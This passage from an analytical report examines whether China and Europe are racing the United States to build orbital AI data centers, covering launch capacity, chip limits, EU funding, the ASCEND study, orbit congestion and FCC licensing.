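China made roughly 90 orbital launches in 2025, about half as many as SpaceX. The largest rocket it flies regularly, the Long March 5B, lifts about 25 tons to low orbit. A one-gigawatt data center would weigh about 14,000 tons if it were as light for its power as SpaceX says AI1 is. Launching it would take more than 550 Long March 5B flights, or about 140 full Starships. China recovered an orbital rocket in 2026, so its launch costs should start to fall, but it would need a much larger reusable rocket to build what Beijing describes.

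China also has less reason to put data centers in orbit. Musk has praised its fast growth in electricity and said the United States can't keep up, according to 新浪财经's *马斯克称AI算力终局在太空，中国电力发展领先全球* (2026). That supports his view that America needs orbital data centers to get around the limits of its own grid. It also implies that China can add AI computing on the ground without waiting for cheap rockets.

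The Chinese company Envision has already opened the first 120 megawatts of an AI campus in Inner Mongolia and leased all of it to large technology companies, according to InternetUA's *SpaceX хоче перенести центри ШІ в космос* (2026). Envision plans to expand the site to over two gigawatts, with about 80% of the electricity coming directly from nearby wind farms. The first phase has as much power as 1,000 AI1s.

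Advanced chips are the tighter limit for China because U.S. export controls restrict what it can buy, and moving to orbit wouldn't ease that. China therefore has a better case for using orbital computing to process satellite data than for general AI. MERICS points out in a study of Chinese satellite internet that China lacks control over ground networks outside its borders. A satellite that analyzes its own data depends less on those networks.

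### Europe's studies and partnerships

Europe started early with the ASCEND study, which found the idea promising if Europe could build a much cleaner rocket. Its target is an operational system from 2030, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). Reaching its goal of one gigawatt by 2050 would require adding an average of 50 megawatts a year, or about 420 AI1s. Thales Alenia Space led the study and would be a natural choice to build the system, which is a reason for some caution about the study's encouraging findings.

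On December 3, 2026, Thales Alenia Space and the American networking company Cisco announced that they would develop Europe's first space computing infrastructure. They want it fully operational in the early 2030s, Telecompaper's *Cisco, Thales Alenia Space target European orbital data centres by early 2030s* reported. Having an American partner is a little awkward for a project that many Europeans support because it would keep their data under European control.

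Other European efforts are small. The European Space Agency worked with the British company Open Cosmos on Φsat-2, the satellite that screens its own images for cloud. The French startup ALATYR wants robots to assemble data centers in orbit. The European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for new technology, has allocated €300 million to space technologies of every kind since 2021, according to EU Space's *Orbital Data Centres workshop looks into the prospects of sovereign computing*. By comparison, Orbital Chenguang's credit lines are worth about €7.4 billion.

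The European Space Policy Institute (ESPI) thinks this is too little. In August 2026 it warned that Europe might end up processing its satellite data on other countries' computers, and it asked the EU to fund a flagship project in its 2028–2034 budget. It had made much the same request in 2025, apparently with little effect.

Europe's obstacles to building orbital data centers go beyond funding. Its largest rocket, Ariane 6, isn't reusable and flew four times in 2025. Europe also has no AI company that buys chips on the scale of SpaceX or Google, so a European orbital data center would have fewer obvious customers. Public funds could pay for a first satellite but couldn't easily create demand for its computing.

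### The case for waiting

Speakers at an EU workshop in May said orbital data centers were "at least decades away" from full operation. They recommended small demonstrations first, and saw the technology as an addition to data centers on the ground. Zuzana Mazanova of the European Commission asked which problems are best solved in orbit. Even so, participants wanted Europe to start coordinating now, and Keith Sequeira of the European Innovation Council complained that the EU too often waits to see what others do.

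Many experts doubt that orbital computing will be cost-effective within a few years, Fortune reported in February. Even Jeff Bezos, whose company applied for 51,600 satellites, has talked of waiting 20 years, according to 凤凰网.

Waiting makes sense for computing that could run equally well on the ground. A satellite that lasts five years gives its owner a temporary lead, since everything launched in 2028 will need replacing by about 2033. Europe could let SpaceX find out whether the cooling works, then buy launches or rent computers at a lower price. But if SpaceX has the only cheap rocket, it could charge high prices or refuse to sell.

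ESPI has the better argument on processing sensitive satellite data. A foreign supplier could cut off Europe's access in a crisis, and Europe would need only a few dozen modest satellites, which it could launch on its existing rockets. This would cost far less than matching Starmind.

Europe can also influence the outcome through regulation. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed a Space Act that would set safety and environmental rules for satellites, including those of foreign companies that serve European customers. If these rules applied to orbital data centers, SpaceX might have to give European regulators some of the information about pollution and collisions that the FCC chose not to weigh, which could lead to a second dispute in Brussels.

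### A race for what?

There is little evidence of a race to build AI computing in orbit. The United States and China have flown little more than test hardware, and most of the Chinese satellites do a job that Starmind isn't designed for.

Competition for orbits is more real, because the best ones are scarce. Beijing's planned data center, at 700 to 800 km, would overlap with one of the sun-synchronous bands in SpaceX's March layout. The first operator to fill a band doesn't own it, but later operators have to fly around its satellites. But a license doesn't put satellites in the band, and SpaceX plans to start below 600 km. If haste led to a serious collision near 725 km, the debris would endanger both American and Chinese satellites.

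The clearest competition so far is for investment. SpaceX raised $75 billion from shareholders with orbital computing as part of its pitch, Chinese banks offered credit to Orbital Chenguang, and ESPI cites Chinese spending in calling for Europe to spend too. Plans in one country help companies in another raise money, whether or not anyone has shown that the satellites will be profitable.

A faster license helps investment by giving shareholders and suppliers more confidence, but it does much less to speed deployment. SpaceX got its license less than ten months after applying, and its factory may begin production in late 2027. If the FCC had spent another year on the environmental and collision questions, SpaceX would still have had its license at about the time the first satellites were ready. The FCC also gave SpaceX until November 2033 to put a single satellite into operation, which is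 hard to reconcile with urgency.

### Launches and budgets to watch

A Chinese satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing power would be the best sign of a real race, because it would show that China was building the same kind of machine as SpaceX. Regular flights of a large, fully reusable Chinese rocket would matter nearly as much, as would a major Chinese AI company signing a contract for computing in orbit when it could instead rent wind-powered computing in Inner Mongolia.

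Three-Body can be judged sooner. To reach 1,000 satellites by the end of 2032, its partners would have to launch more than 150 a year, compared with 14 in the first 15 months. If they launched 150 in 2027, the plan would be credible as a network for satellite data, but not as a rival to Starmind. Orbital Chenguang's progress is better judged by how much of its $8.4 billion it borrows and spends on satellites.

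The EU's 2028–2034 budget will show how far Europe intends to go. A few hundred million euros would pay for demonstrations and perhaps a small network for government data. Competing with SpaceX on general AI computing would cost billions for chips and satellites, and would also require a reusable heavy rocket, which Europe doesn't have.
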